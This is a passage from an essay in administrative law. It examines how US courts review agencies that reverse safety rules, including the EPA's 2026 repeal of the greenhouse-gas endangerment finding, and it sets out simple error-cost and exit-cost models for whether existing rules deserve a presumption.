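The Supreme Court has applied Fox in several cases since 2009. None of the three discussed here depended on an agency contradicting its own scientific findings, so we can learn more from them about the general test than about how demanding the exception is.

In 2011, the Department of Labor decided that service advisors, the employees who sell repair work at car dealerships, were entitled to overtime pay. It had treated them as exempt for decades, and dealerships had set their pay accordingly. The Supreme Court reviewed the change in *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2016). Justice Kennedy, whose separate opinion in *Fox* had stressed earlier findings, wrote for the majority. He repeated Scalia's test, including the sentence about disregarding the facts behind an earlier policy, and held that the department had not given the reasoned explanation that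 its change of position and the dealerships' reliance required. Courts therefore had to interpret the overtime law without giving the department's view controlling weight. The department's change had increased protection for workers, so in *Encino* the Court applied the exceptions to a tightening.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Trump administration's repeal of Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) was arbitrary and capricious. DACA shielded people brought to the United States as children from deportation and made them eligible for work permits and other benefits. The administration ended it mainly because the Attorney General had concluded that it was unlawful. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the department had not considered a more limited alternative, such as dropping the benefits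 while continuing to spare people from deportation, and had not addressed whether anyone had legitimately relied on the programme. Even if the Attorney General was right about the benefits, the department still had to decide whether to keep the protection from deportation. An agency that repeals a rule on legal grounds must therefore still explain any choice the law leaves open.

In FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments (2025), makers of flavoured e-cigarettes complained that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had departed from its guidance when it rejected their applications. The Court unanimously held that the FDA had not unlawfully changed its position. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Alito wrote that an agency may change its position if it gives a reasoned explanation, shows that it knows it is changing course, and takes serious reliance interests into account. Carlton Fields'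 *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, a law firm's note on the decision, divides the test into two steps. A court first asks whether the agency changed an existing policy and, if so, whether it explained the change properly.

Alito's short formula includes reliance but not earlier findings. The omission probably means little, because the companies complained about guidance and Alito did not reject the fuller test in Fox and Encino. The first step should help agencies that have issued long, loosely worded guidance, since challengers may be unable to show that the guidance amounted to a policy. That step should rarely help an agency that repeals a published safety rule, because the repeal is plainly a change.

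People protected by a safety rule may also claim to have relied on it, though before Regents the Supreme Court mostly considered reliance by people the rules bound. Vester, in *Turning Square Corners* (2025), notes that Roberts called the expectations of DACA recipients' families, employers and communities "noteworthy", and argues that the Court had never before required an agency to acknowledge reliance by people who benefit only indirectly from a policy. Lower courts have since extended the idea, for example to unions that had bargained with employers under a settled legal rule. The same reasoning could cover a city that planned its hospitals or flood defences around a federal standard. It fits less well for someone who benefits from cleaner air but has not arranged anything around the rule. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes*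 (2025) quotes Alito's statement that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest. Even when protected people's reliance counts, the agency only has to consider it and may still decide against them.

### The repeal of the greenhouse-gas endangerment finding

In February 2026 the EPA repealed an endangerment finding that rested on an unusually large body of science. Such a finding is the agency's judgment that emissions from new vehicles contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare" (quoted in the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation*, 2026). If the agency makes this judgment, the Clean Air Act requires it to set emission standards for those vehicles. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* divides the judgment into two parts, whether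 the pollution is dangerous and whether the emissions contribute to it.

The EPA made both findings for greenhouse gases in December 2009. It concluded that six gases together, from all sources worldwide, were the largest human cause of climate change. It found, from reviews of the scientific literature, that climate change could increase illness and death through higher temperatures, worse air quality and extreme weather. It calculated that American vehicles produced 4.3 percent of the world's annual greenhouse-gas emissions. The agency admitted that it would usually want a larger share before calling a source a contributor to local pollution, but it reasoned that a global problem requires even small contributors to act.

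EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) withdrew both findings and repealed all the greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles, which went back to the 2012 model year. The agency gave three main grounds:

- The statute: on its best reading, the Act covers pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure and does not reach global climate change.
- Major questions: under this doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides matters of vast economic and political significance, and the EPA concluded that it had none.
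- Futility: according to the agency's modelling, even eliminating all greenhouse-gas emissions from every vehicle in the country would change global temperature and sea level by less than the margin of error in measuring them.

The proposal, EPA (2025), had gone further, arguing in the alternative that the agency analysed the scientific record unreasonably in 2009 and that later developments cast significant doubt on its findings. It also argued that no available vehicle technology could address the danger without risking greater harm, and that expensive new cars keep people in older ones that are less safe and emit more. The final rule left out all of these grounds. The EPA wrote that its Administrator still had concerns about the 2009 analysis but was not basing the repeal on a new finding.

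Challenges to the repeal go to the D.C. Circuit. Before the repeal took effect on April 20, the law firm Davis Polk (2026) reported that opponents had already sued and that it expected the dispute to reach the Supreme Court.

### Which of the EPA's grounds trigger the exception

The scientific argument that the EPA dropped would have triggered the exception most clearly. The agency would have had to explain why the evidence no longer supported its earlier findings on heat, air quality and extreme weather. The arguments about technology and car prices would probably have triggered it too, since the EPA had defended its standards as achievable and worth their cost when it adopted them.

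The EPA's two legal grounds do not trigger the duty to answer its earlier findings. If the Act does not cover global climate change, the standards would be unlawful even if all the 2009 findings were true. Breyer would require an agency to explain why it changed its view of the law as well as its view of the facts, but the EPA could probably do so here. It says that it understood the statute correctly as late as 2008 and misread it in 2009. Regents helps the challengers less than it might seem to, because an agency with no authority over a subject has no milder alternative to consider. Their better argument is that the EPA is wrong about the law. In Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act, and the agency has to show that its new reading is consistent with that decision.

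The EPA's futility argument is harder to classify. The 2009 figure measured the vehicles' share of emissions and the 2026 modelling measures an effect on temperature and sea level, so both could be accurate. But the agency concluded in 2009 that the share was large enough to matter, and it now concludes that eliminating it would make no material difference. The EPA could reply that the two conclusions differ over the meaning of "contribute", which is a question of law. That seems only half right, because the agency also uses the modelling to argue that keeping the standards would be unreasonable whatever the statute means. The exception should apply to that argument, and a court should ask why an effect of this size justified regulation for more than 15 years but no longer does. Courts may never reach that question, because the legal grounds would be enough to sustain the repeal if they were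 accepted.

The repeal gives the original claim some support. The EPA proposed to contest the science and then decided not to, as one would expect if contradicting recorded findings is difficult. Jackson Walker's *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding, Repeals All Vehicle GHG Standards*, another law firm's note, describes a strategy of relying on statutory authority instead of debating climate science. But the agency had another reason to prefer legal grounds. A later administration could use new findings to reverse a repeal based on scientific doubts, but only Congress could give the EPA the power to set such standards if the courts hold that the Act doesn't. Davis Polk believes the repeal ultimately aims to impede greenhouse-gas regulation under the Act more broadly, which fits this second explanation better.

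Not every agency can avoid answering its earlier findings by arguing that it lacks legal authority. In 1981 NHTSA could not plausibly have claimed that a statute about car safety gave it no power over seatbelts, so it had to argue about how many people would wear them. The earlier-findings exception therefore probably protects rules that are clearly within an agency's authority much better than rules whose legal basis is open to dispute. Greenhouse-gas standards were always vulnerable to a challenge to the agency's authority, however strong the science behind them.

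### Whether review of reversals is becoming stricter

Vester finds that courts have become stricter about policy changes since Regents. He read every Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit opinion citing State Farm, and every published federal decision citing Regents, up to January 2024. He describes three periods. Before the mid-1980s, courts looked closely at changes that threatened the people a rule protected. For the next few decades, they mostly deferred to agencies but made exceptions for companies that had invested in reliance on the old policy. Since 2020, lower courts have often required agencies to consider both protected people's reliance on the old policy and milder alternatives to repeal.

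This is good evidence about what judges write, but weaker evidence that safety rules have become harder to repeal. Many of the prominent cases involve President Biden's reversals of Trump-era immigration policies, and the Supreme Court later overturned some of those rulings. Vester's systematic reading also stopped more than a year before Wages and White Lion, which Carlton Fields presents as a reminder that courts still defer to agencies. The trend Vester describes depends more on reliance and alternatives than on earlier findings.

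Dana and Barsa want courts to be stricter about findings in particular. Judges defer to agencies largely because they trust the agencies' technical expertise, and Dana and Barsa think that trust is hardest to justify when an agency reverses itself on a partisan issue just after an election. They take seriously the objections that judges may be as polarised as agencies and may be unable to tell good science from bad, but think a hard look is better than none.

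Other scholars favour leniency. As Vester reports, Cristina Rodríguez argues that requiring agencies to justify every change rigorously can obstruct democratic politics, and Daniel Deacon warns lower courts against making agencies consider modifying a programme whenever they want to end it. Bolinder goes further in *Dodging Chevron's Redux* (2026), arguing that arbitrary-and-capricious review should be extremely deferential. He relies on cases that predate the Administrative Procedure Act, including a 1936 decision in which Justice Cardozo said a court should intervene only if the agency's order expressed "a whim rather than an exercise of judgment". Those cases support deference on policy, but Bolinder accepts that courts at the time still looked for the agency's reasons. An agency that ignored its own estimate of deaths might well fail that test too.

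Bolinder would combine this leniency with strict review of law, with judges deciding legal questions for themselves before reviewing the agency's reasoning. This would change the safest way for an agency to avoid answering its earlier findings. Courts would give no deference to the EPA's reading of the Clean Air Act, but an agency that kept its old figures and openly gave less weight to the lives at stake would be unlikely to lose in court if the statute allowed that choice.

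## Whether an existing safety rule deserves a presumption in its favour

A presumption in favour of an existing rule means the rule stays when the arguments for and against it are close. In *Fox*, Justice Stevens wanted courts to apply a strong presumption, but Justice Scalia found no basis for it in the Administrative Procedure Act. They disagreed about the law, which leaves open whether such a presumption makes sense.

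Two arguments support a presumption in favour of an existing safety rule. One is that the rule reflects knowledge its critics may lack. The other is that wrongly loosening a safety rule does more damage than wrongly keeping it. People often conflate these arguments, but the first is about preserving knowledge and the second is about preventing harm.

### The argument from settled judgment

White's presumption in State Farm, which treats a settled policy as the agency's informed judgment, came from the Supreme Court's *Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. Wichita Board of Trade* (1973). The Interstate Commerce Commission had let railways charge separately for inspecting grain in transit, which their ordinary freight rates had previously covered. Justice Thurgood Marshall faulted the commission for not explaining clearly enough why it had departed from its earlier cases. The argument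 had nothing to do with safety, and it would protect any settled rule, whether strict or lax.

The presumption's first premise is that someone once made an informed judgment. That is often true of major safety rules, but any such judgment is partly a forecast. In 1977 NHTSA correctly found that airbags save lives but wrongly predicted which safety devices manufacturers would fit. The finding still deserved weight in 1981, but the forecast no longer did, because the manufacturers' actual plans were known by then.

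The repeal was also an informed judgment. If an agency's expertise gives its decisions weight, its latest decision has a good claim to the most weight, because the agency made it with more information. It is also hard to call a requirement settled when, in White's words, it had been "imposed, amended, rescinded, reimposed, and now rescinded again". A defender of the presumption can reply that the weight comes from testing rather than official approval, so a rule that several administrations have examined and kept has earned more trust than one reversed at the first election. That is reasonable, but it gives little reason to protect a rule adopted shortly before a change of government.

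The second premise is that the old judgment is still good evidence today. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews significant regulations, challenged this in an October 2025 memo, *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*. The memo points out that agencies always adopt rules under uncertainty, because they have to predict costs and benefits, and argues that an agency has a powerful case for repeal if experience shows that the costs exceed the benefits. Stawasz, in *OIRA's Bad Benefit-Cost Analysis*, replies that a rule can also turn out better than predicted, and that at least some agencies have a history of overstating what their rules will cost. White had similarly argued that changing circumstances are no more likely, in the abstract, to call for repealing a rule than for revising or extending it. OIRA is right that a failed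 forecast is a good reason to reconsider a particular rule, but it has not shown that forecasts usually err in the direction that favours repeal.

Experience with a rule is also easy to misread. If an agency's enforcement history shows few violations, the rule may have been unnecessary from the start, as OIRA suggests the agency can reasonably argue. But it may also be that companies are obeying a useful rule, just as a road may have few deaths because of its speed limit. To tell these explanations apart, the agency needs a comparison with places that have no such rule, or with the years before it.

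Another objection is that people tend to prefer an arrangement simply because it already exists, and this status quo bias is not evidence that the arrangement is good. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for it in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Someone who thinks that raising the 60-mile-an-hour truck limit to 65 would make things worse should also consider lowering it to 55. If that seems worse too, they need to explain why 60 happens to be the best limit. Perhaps the agency compared several limits before choosing it, or hauliers have planned their routes around it. If they have no such reason, they probably prefer 60 just because it is familiar.

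The argument from knowledge also gives little reason to favour an existing rule when officials agree about the facts but disagree about priorities. Kozel and Pojanowski consider it neither surprising nor destabilising for new officials with their own worldviews to revise an earlier policy judgment, provided that they acknowledge the change and take account of reliance. If an earlier official put preventing road deaths ahead of faster deliveries, later officials can reverse that decision without losing any knowledge. The argument therefore supports a modest presumption in favour of findings that an agency has tested, most of which the earlier-findings exception in *Fox* already protects.

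### The cost of being wrong

The second argument can support a much stronger presumption, because it applies even when nobody knows whether the rule works. People may die if an agency removes a rule that was needed, whereas companies and their customers waste money if it keeps one that was not. The agency should therefore be more certain that it is right before it loosens the rule than before it keeps it.

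How much surer we should be before loosening a rule depends on how much we would lose from each possible mistake. Let H be the loss from loosening a rule that is needed, and K the loss from keeping one that is not. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | The rule is needed | The rule is unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule | No loss | K = 100 |
| Loosen the rule | H = 900 | No loss |

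Let q be the probability that the rule is unnecessary. The expected loss is q × K from keeping the rule and (1 − q) × H from loosening it. Loosening is better when (1 − q) × H < q × K, that is, when q > H/(H + K). With these numbers the threshold is 900/1,000, or 90 percent. If officials are only 80 percent sure that the rule is unnecessary, the expected loss is 80 from keeping it and 180 from loosening it, so they should keep it even though it is probably unnecessary.

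By the same arithmetic, adopting the rule makes sense whenever the chance that it is needed is above 10 percent. Adopting and loosening therefore require very different levels of proof. An agency needs only a modest suspicion of danger to impose the rule, but near certainty of safety to remove it.

Yet the two thresholds are equivalent, since a 10 percent chance that the rule is needed is a 90 percent chance that it is unnecessary. Officials who put q at 85 percent should keep the rule if they have it and adopt it if they do not. Unequal error costs therefore support a presumption in favour of safety, but not an additional presumption in favour of existing rules. Anyone who defends an old rule on this ground must also accept that the agency should adopt new rules that are probably unnecessary, as long as the possible harm is large enough. Many people who would keep the old rule will hesitate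 to adopt the new ones. They may think that K is higher than they first assumed, or they may be relying on some other argument.

An existing rule can have an advantage in this model if companies have already spent money to comply. Suppose half of K is the price of equipment they have bought and cannot resell. Repeal saves only the other half, so K is 50 for an agency considering repeal but 100 for one considering adoption. The threshold for loosening rises to 900/950, or about 95 percent. This advantage disappears as the equipment wears out and companies have to replace it.

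The conclusion reverses if H and K change places. A rule might make doctors wait for years of further trials before they may use a new treatment. If the treatment is safe and effective, patients die while they wait. If keeping an unneeded rule does 900 units of harm and loosening a needed one does 100, the agency should loosen the rule once it sees more than a 10 percent chance that the rule is unnecessary, and adopt it only if it is more than 90 percent sure that the rule is needed. This rule and the previous one are both safety rules in the ordinary sense, so we can't tell which mistake is worse just from knowing that something is a safety rule. Someone has to estimate H and K for the rule in question.

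### What a cost of switching adds

Adopting or loosening a rule has costs of its own. Inspectors need retraining, companies redesign products, and lawyers argue over what the new text means. This cost is S, set here at 50. An agency that has the rule should now loosen it only if (1 − q) × H + S is less than q × K, so the threshold for q rises to (H + S)/(H + K). An agency without the rule should adopt it only if q is below (H − S)/(H + K).

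| | Loosen when q is above | Tighten when q is below |
|---|---|---|
| H = 900, K = 100, no switching cost | 90% | 90% |
| H = 900, K = 100, S = 50 | 95% | 85% |
| H = 100, K = 900, no switching cost | 10% | 10% |
| H = 100, K = 900, S = 50 | 15% | 5% |

In the second row, between 85 and 95 percent, an agency should keep the rule if it already has it and should not adopt it if it doesn't. This is a presumption in favour of the status quo, and it applies to tightening as much as to loosening.

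In *Arbitrariness Review and Climate Change*, Sunstein defends strict review partly on grounds like these. He argues that when courts demand detailed reasons, they reduce the risk of large-scale instability, in which political considerations override scientific and economic judgments. That would be a reason to apply the same strict review to a new administration's repeals and to its successor's new rules.

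The presumption is stronger when the switching cost, S, is larger. If S were more than 100 in the first example, no degree of confidence would justify loosening the rule, because the change would cost more than the unneeded rule. But an agency pays S once, while the costs of a bad rule continue for as long as the rule does, so switching costs should rarely justify keeping a rule that would otherwise last for decades. Switching costs can also differ between adopting a rule and loosening it. White thought that removing a regulation might avoid the expense of introducing one, which suggests a smaller S for loosening. But Stawasz notes that companies have sometimes opposed deregulation because they had already invested in compliance.

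### Irreversible harm and precaution

In the model so far, the agency decides only once. In practice, it can often loosen a rule, watch what happens and restore the rule if things go badly. Whether it can do this makes a large difference.

Suppose, using the original numbers and ignoring switching costs, that both kinds of cost build up evenly over ten years. Officials are 92 percent sure that the rule is unnecessary, and they will know for certain in a year. If they loosen it now, there is an 8 percent chance that they are wrong and can restore it only after a year of harm costing 90, so the expected cost is 7.2. If they wait, there is a 92 percent chance that they keep a useless rule for a year at a cost of 10, so the expected cost is 9.2, which makes loosening now slightly better.

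But suppose the rule protects a wetland that developers will drain as soon as the rule is loosened. A mistake would then cost the full 900, because restoring the rule would not bring back the wetland. The expected cost of loosening rises to 72, while the cost of waiting is still 9.2. Loosening the rule without waiting would make sense only if the officials were about 99 percent sure it was not a mistake.

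A harm is irreversible in the sense that matters here if the agency cannot stop it after learning of its mistake. Every road death is irreversible, but a government that raises a speed limit and sees deaths increase can lower it again the next year. The argument also depends on the agency having some prospect of learning more, because if no study is coming, waiting only prolongs the burden of the rule. White's view that an agency should generally explain a decision to repeal a rule without first seeking more evidence fits this reasoning, since NHTSA could have found out more about belt use.

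Under a common form of the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious or irreversible harm. Applied to an existing rule, this means that doubt about whether the rule works is not enough to justify dropping it. The usual objection is that the rule itself may cause serious harm. Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle give no guidance, because every option carries risks and so the principle forbids acting, not acting and everything in between. The EPA used a version of this argument when it proposed repealing its greenhouse-gas standards, claiming that expensive new cars keep people driving older, less safe ones.

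Sunstein's objection refutes the idea that precaution always favours the stricter rule. The risks may still be unequal, so an agency that points to a risk on the other side has to estimate it. Irreversibility can also count against tightening a rule. Once carmakers have spent a billion dollars on new equipment, repealing the requirement does not return the money, so an agency that expects better evidence soon may have reason to wait before adopting one.

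### From a decision threshold to stricter review

Suppose everyone agrees that an agency should be 90 percent sure before it loosens a particular rule. The agency can apply that standard itself when it makes the decision. If it does so honestly and competently, a court can simply ask whether the evidence supports the agency's conclusion, as it would for any other decision.

A judge who adds a further margin will make things worse. Suppose the agency is correctly 95 percent sure that loosening the rule is safe, but the judge insists on 97. Keeping the rule has an expected loss of 95, compared with 45 for loosening it, so the judge's caution adds 50. The high threshold already accounted for the danger of loosening, and the judge counts it twice.

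Stricter review of decisions to loosen safety rules makes sense if the reviewer has reason to think that the agency's estimates are biased in one direction. If officials who report 92 percent confidence are usually entitled to only 85, they will remove rules that they ought to keep. The bias must also be greater when agencies loosen rules than when they tighten them, because general carelessness would justify strict review of everything agencies do.

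Judges on the D.C. Circuit once reviewed deregulation closely because, in Vester's account, they believed the agencies responsible were not responsive enough to the people the rules protected, and they assumed that Congress favoured regulation. Merrick Garland, who had worked on State Farm's side of the airbag case and later became a judge on the same court, wrote an article on deregulation in 1985. According to its abstract, reprinted in Notice & Comment's *Merrick Garland, Aspiring Administrative Law Professor*, courts had largely stopped seeing agencies as quasi-legislatures that balance the interests of competing groups, and were putting more emphasis on keeping agencies faithful to the purposes of Congress.

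Garland's account offers a better basis for review than sympathy with one group, because a court can compare an agency's reasons with a statute. It can also produce an asymmetry between regulating and not regulating, since Shapiro argues that a statute telling an agency to protect people is not neutral between the two. In his view, such a statute sets both a maximum and a minimum level of regulation, and he complains that courts enforce only the maximum when an agency declines to act.

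But most safety statutes have more than one purpose. The 1966 Act required the Secretary of Transportation to reduce deaths and injuries, but also to set "practicable" standards and consider whether they were reasonable. An agency can neglect either the protective purpose or these limits on it. Fidelity to the statute therefore justifies extra suspicion of loosening only when there is some sign that the agency has stopped pursuing the protective purpose, or when industry pressure gives it a motive to stop. A court would need to find one of these conditions in the case before it, since the same agency may be under pressure to tighten its rules a few years later.

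### The case for reviewing repeals more leniently

Some opponents of regulation think the asymmetry should run the other way. Law & Liberty's *The State Farm Case and the Promotion of Deregulation* suggests requiring a stronger case from an agency to impose a rule than to remove one, for two reasons. Imposing a rule coerces the public, and removing it withdraws that coercion. Agencies may also tend to regulate too much, because regulation generally benefits them. The post calls State Farm a lost opportunity, but it also says that strict review deters regulation in general and that opponents of regulation have reason to be grateful for it.

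The point about coercion has some force. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, arguably for as long as the restriction lasts. A company should not have to keep obeying a rule that nobody can still defend merely because the agency has not finished writing its explanation.

The principle is less helpful where the evidence is mixed, because other people also have something at stake. Stawasz asks what has become of liberty for communities that breathe dirty air or work in needlessly dangerous conditions. His objection is strongest for rules against pollution, which protect people who never agreed to the risk, and weaker for a rule such as the ignition interlock, which mostly protected drivers from their own decisions. A liberty-based case for lenient review would therefore have to distinguish between these kinds of rule, which the Law & Liberty post does not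 do.

In its memo, OIRA tries to turn the same idea into something agencies can count. It accepts that courts apply the same arbitrary-and-capricious standard to regulation and deregulation, but encourages agencies to include "private-conduct liberty benefits" when they justify a repeal. In the error-cost model, this would increase K. If an unneeded rule costs 100 in money and also takes away freedom valued at 100, the threshold for loosening falls from 90 percent to about 82 percent. Like the danger of loosening, the value of liberty changes how sure the agency should be, but it does not by itself show that judges should check the agency's work less carefully.

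Stawasz objects that the increase counts the same benefit twice. The benefits of repealing a rule are roughly the costs the agency recorded when it adopted the rule. If repeal lets consumers buy more goods, or the same goods for less, ordinary economic analysis already captures the gain. He adds that if repeal created a special benefit, an agency could produce it by adopting a rule just to repeal it later. He is persuasive about goods and prices. Some people also resent being told what to do, apart from anything they pay or lose, as the reaction to the interlock showed. A cost estimate may well miss that resentment, but the agency should have counted it when it adopted the rule, so it is no reason to treat repeal as unique.

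The claim that agencies regulate too much is harder to test. Stawasz cites OIRA figures for the 2023 fiscal year, in which major rules with quantified effects had benefits of at least $49 billion and costs of at most $19 billion. If those estimates are sound, repealing the rules would cost at least 2.6 times as much as it saved. This is useful evidence about the rules as a group, but it comes from within the government. An agency biased towards regulating would probably also overestimate benefits, so the figures give little reassurance to someone who suspects such a bias.

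Shapiro's history counts against the idea that agencies have a constant bias. The federal workplace-safety agency issued no new health standards for five years under President Reagan, and in 2017 agencies reported 67 deregulatory actions and three regulatory ones. An agency's bias seems to depend a good deal on who is running it. That undermines the case for any permanent rule on how strictly to review repeals, whether lenient or strict.

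Procedure already favours loosening in some respects. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a 30-day wait before a new rule takes effect, but it lets an agency skip the wait for a rule that relieves a restriction. This exemption is easy to defend, since people need much less time to prepare for losing a duty than for taking on a new one. OIRA's memo also sets a presumptive limit of 28 days for the office's review of deregulatory actions that rest on a factual record, compared with the usual 90 days for regulations. The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025) quotes the memo's explanation that delay places significant burdens on the administration's agenda.

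The memo goes much further for rules that an agency considers plainly unlawful. It tells agencies to repeal them without waiting for a court to rule against them, and without public comment, on the ground that no comment could make an unlawful rule lawful. The agency must be convinced that the rule is unlawful and have a "reasonably good chance of success" in court. Stawasz thinks this may well violate the Administrative Procedure Act. OIRA also assumes that the agency has read the statute correctly, which a comment might dispute. If the agency has misread it, a safety rule could be removed before the people it protects had any chance to point out the mistake.

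## Whether rules that are hard to loosen are adopted less often

Officials may judge less reliably when they loosen a safety rule than when they adopt it, partly because people usually ask to relax a rule when it stops them from doing what they want. Until then, it burdens them little. This is one reason to review loosening more strictly. In 1981, for example, NHTSA postponed and then dropped its passive-restraint requirement as the first deadline for carmakers approached.

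Opponents of stricter review worry that if rule-makers know a rule will be hard to loosen, they may adopt a weaker or vaguer one, or none at all. They also worry that rules nobody needs any more may accumulate.

### Time inconsistency

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a general form of the timing problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best for someone when they make it but not when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose a teacher announces an exam because she wants her class to study. By the morning of the exam the students have studied, so she could cancel it and save herself the marking. But if they expect her to cancel, they won't study, so she does better if she can't change her mind.

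Kydland and Prescott gave the example of houses on a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built there, and it can discourage building by refusing to pay for flood defences. But once the houses exist, it makes sense to protect them, and people who foresee this build anyway.

Safety promises can fail in the same way. For example, a chemical company might win a town's consent for a new plant by promising to shut it down whenever a sensor detects a leak above a certain level. When the sensor first goes off, the company already has the town's consent, and shutting down would mean losing a week's production. Its managers may sincerely conclude that the limit was too cautious, but the town has good reason to distrust that conclusion because it benefits the company.

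Yet the managers also know more by then. They may have learned that the sensor gives false alarms, which they could not have known when they made the promise. The original promise may also have been unreliable, because making it required no sacrifice at the time and the people who took credit for it may have left before anyone had to keep it. If rule-makers often promise too much, some later loosening corrects that mistake.

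A reviewer can partly separate these cases by asking whether the rule-makers foresaw the situation they now want to escape. The company knew from the start that shutdowns would be expensive, so the expense is a poor reason to abandon the promise. A faulty sensor is a better reason. NHTSA also had a better reason in 1981, because it had not foreseen that manufacturers would choose detachable belts.

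The argument is also weaker for an agency than for a company that sets its own rules. NHTSA did not have to pay for airbags. Manufacturers and politicians could pressure it, but its officials did not face the direct temptation that the chemical company's managers did.

### How the cost of leaving affects the decision to join

A small model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows when a difficult exit discourages adoption. A company is considering a safety commitment that would bring it a benefit of 10, perhaps from good publicity. Conditions later turn bad with probability 0.4, and keeping the commitment then causes a loss of 50. Otherwise keeping it causes no loss. The company can abandon the commitment at a loss of e, which accounts for the evidence, explanation and embarrassment that leaving involves.

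If conditions turn bad, the company will pay the smaller of e and 50, so its expected gain from adopting is the benefit minus 0.4 × min(e, 50). The table assumes that the company keeps its word when e equals 50.

| Exit cost e | Benefit | Expected cost | Expected gain | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 8 | 2 | Adopts, and abandons if conditions turn bad |
| 40 | 10 | 16 | −6 | Does not adopt |
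| 50 or more | 10 | 20 | −10 | Does not adopt |
| 50 or more, and outsiders value credibility | 25 | 20 | 5 | Adopts and keeps the commitment |

With a benefit of 10, the company stops adopting the rule once the exit cost rises above 25. In the last row, customers or insurers reward a commitment with a benefit of 25, but only if they can see that the company will keep it. The company then gains more from a difficult exit than from an easy one, so it would choose a rule that is hard to loosen.

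At an exit cost of 40, the company won't adopt the commitment, and outsiders wouldn't trust it if the company did. So a reviewer who makes commitments somewhat harder to leave could reduce the number adopted without increasing outsiders' trust in them.

A strict exit test works only if someone rewards credibility or can require adoption. If a law required the commitment, the company would have to adopt it despite an expected loss of 10, and the high exit cost would then keep the company from abandoning it. Without a reward or a requirement, the strict test leaves the public with no commitment. How much the public loses depends on when the danger arises. A commitment that lapses in bad conditions is still useful if it prevents harm in ordinary times. But if the danger arises mainly in bad conditions, as with the leaking plant, such a commitment offers little except false reassurance.

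The exit cost can vary with the company's reason for leaving. Suppose that in half of the bad cases the commitment has become pointless, and the company can show this at a cost of 5. In the other half, people still need the protection, and leaving costs 50. The expected cost of adopting falls from 20 to 11 (0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 50), so a much smaller reward would persuade the company to adopt. This favours a test like Breyer's why-change duty, which is easy to satisfy with a good answer, over one that makes every exit difficult, provided reviewers can recognise a good answer.

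The model also assumes that whoever adopts a commitment bears the burden of leaving it. Government officials often expect that burden to fall on their successors. *New Challenges for Federal Regulations* (Revesz, 2025) reports that during the last two years of the Biden administration, agencies published priority rules earlier in the president's final year than previous administrations had, which shielded the rules better from a hostile successor. Agencies also drafted rules more carefully so that some parts could survive if a court struck down others. Revesz ran the White House office that reviews regulations at the time, so he is describing work he helped to direct. Even so, these agencies evidently wanted their rules to be hard to undo. When officials expect an opponent to take over, the difficulty of undoing a rule can be a reason to adopt it.

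### Vague promises and ratchets

Rule-makers who dislike a strict exit test can make a vague promise instead of none. If they promise to take "appropriate measures", nobody can later prove that they have changed course. In the model, this lowers e without openly changing the exit test. The e-cigarette case suggests that agencies gain a similar advantage from loosely worded guidance.

The worry about outdated rules is strongest in a ratchet, a system in which officials can easily tighten rules but hardly ever loosen them. Suppose an agency adopts 20 rules a year and one in ten proves useless. If it can never drop a rule, it will have 20 useless ones after a decade. This can happen even if the agency isn't biased towards regulation, because it can correct only the rules that are too weak. A ratchet also makes experiments risky, so officials who might have tried a strict limit for two years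 will hesitate if they expect it to be permanent.

American courts formally apply the same test whether an agency tightens a rule or loosens it. Agencies also generally revise their rules after adopting them. In *Dynamic Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues (2017) examined four regulatory programmes at the EPA, the federal workplace-safety agency and the FCC, and counted 462 revisions to 183 original rules. Agencies had revised most of the rules at least once, sometimes before the rule took effect, and regulated companies had prompted many of the changes.

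This is good evidence against the idea that rules rarely change once an agency has issued them. But the revisions include corrections and clarifications as well as policy changes, so the total does not show how often agencies removed a burden that no longer served its purpose. Wagner and colleagues also warn that agencies often revise rules without public comment, and that well-organised groups may benefit at the expense of the wider public. A system can therefore make formal repeal difficult while letting companies get relief through a series of small amendments.

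### Whether court review slows rulemaking

Researchers have mostly studied the related question of whether demanding review discourages agencies from making rules in general, an effect usually called ossification. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, McGarity (1992) argued that procedures, required analyses and outside review had made rulemaking so burdensome that agencies were looking for less public ways to make policy. He largely blamed the courts, because agencies had to assemble an enormous record to survive a legal challenge.

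NHTSA's history fits this account. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) summarises work by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, who found that the agency lost six of twelve court cases over its rules but only one over its recalls of defective vehicles. It moved from setting standards in advance to relying almost entirely on recalls. This is a plausible example of deterrence, but it concerns one agency, and the courts discouraged NHTSA by making rules hard to adopt. Nothing in this history suggests that NHTSA held back because it feared it could not repeal a rule later.

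Yackee and Yackee tested the broader claim with data from the U.S. Department of the Interior, whose main agencies existed throughout the study period. They matched 2,792 proposals that the department had opened to public comment between 1950 and 1990 with the resulting final rules. They then compared the years up to 1975 with later years, when rulemaking had supposedly ossified.

The department's average yearly output of proposals and final rules rose by more than 50 percent. The share of proposals that became final rules fell only slightly, from nearly 89 percent to nearly 88 percent. But rules took longer to finalise. Of the proposals that the department eventually finalised, about 80 percent were final within 200 days in the earlier period and about 40 percent in the later one. Still, about 90 percent of the later group were final within two years, and only 17 rules in the whole dataset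 took five years or more.

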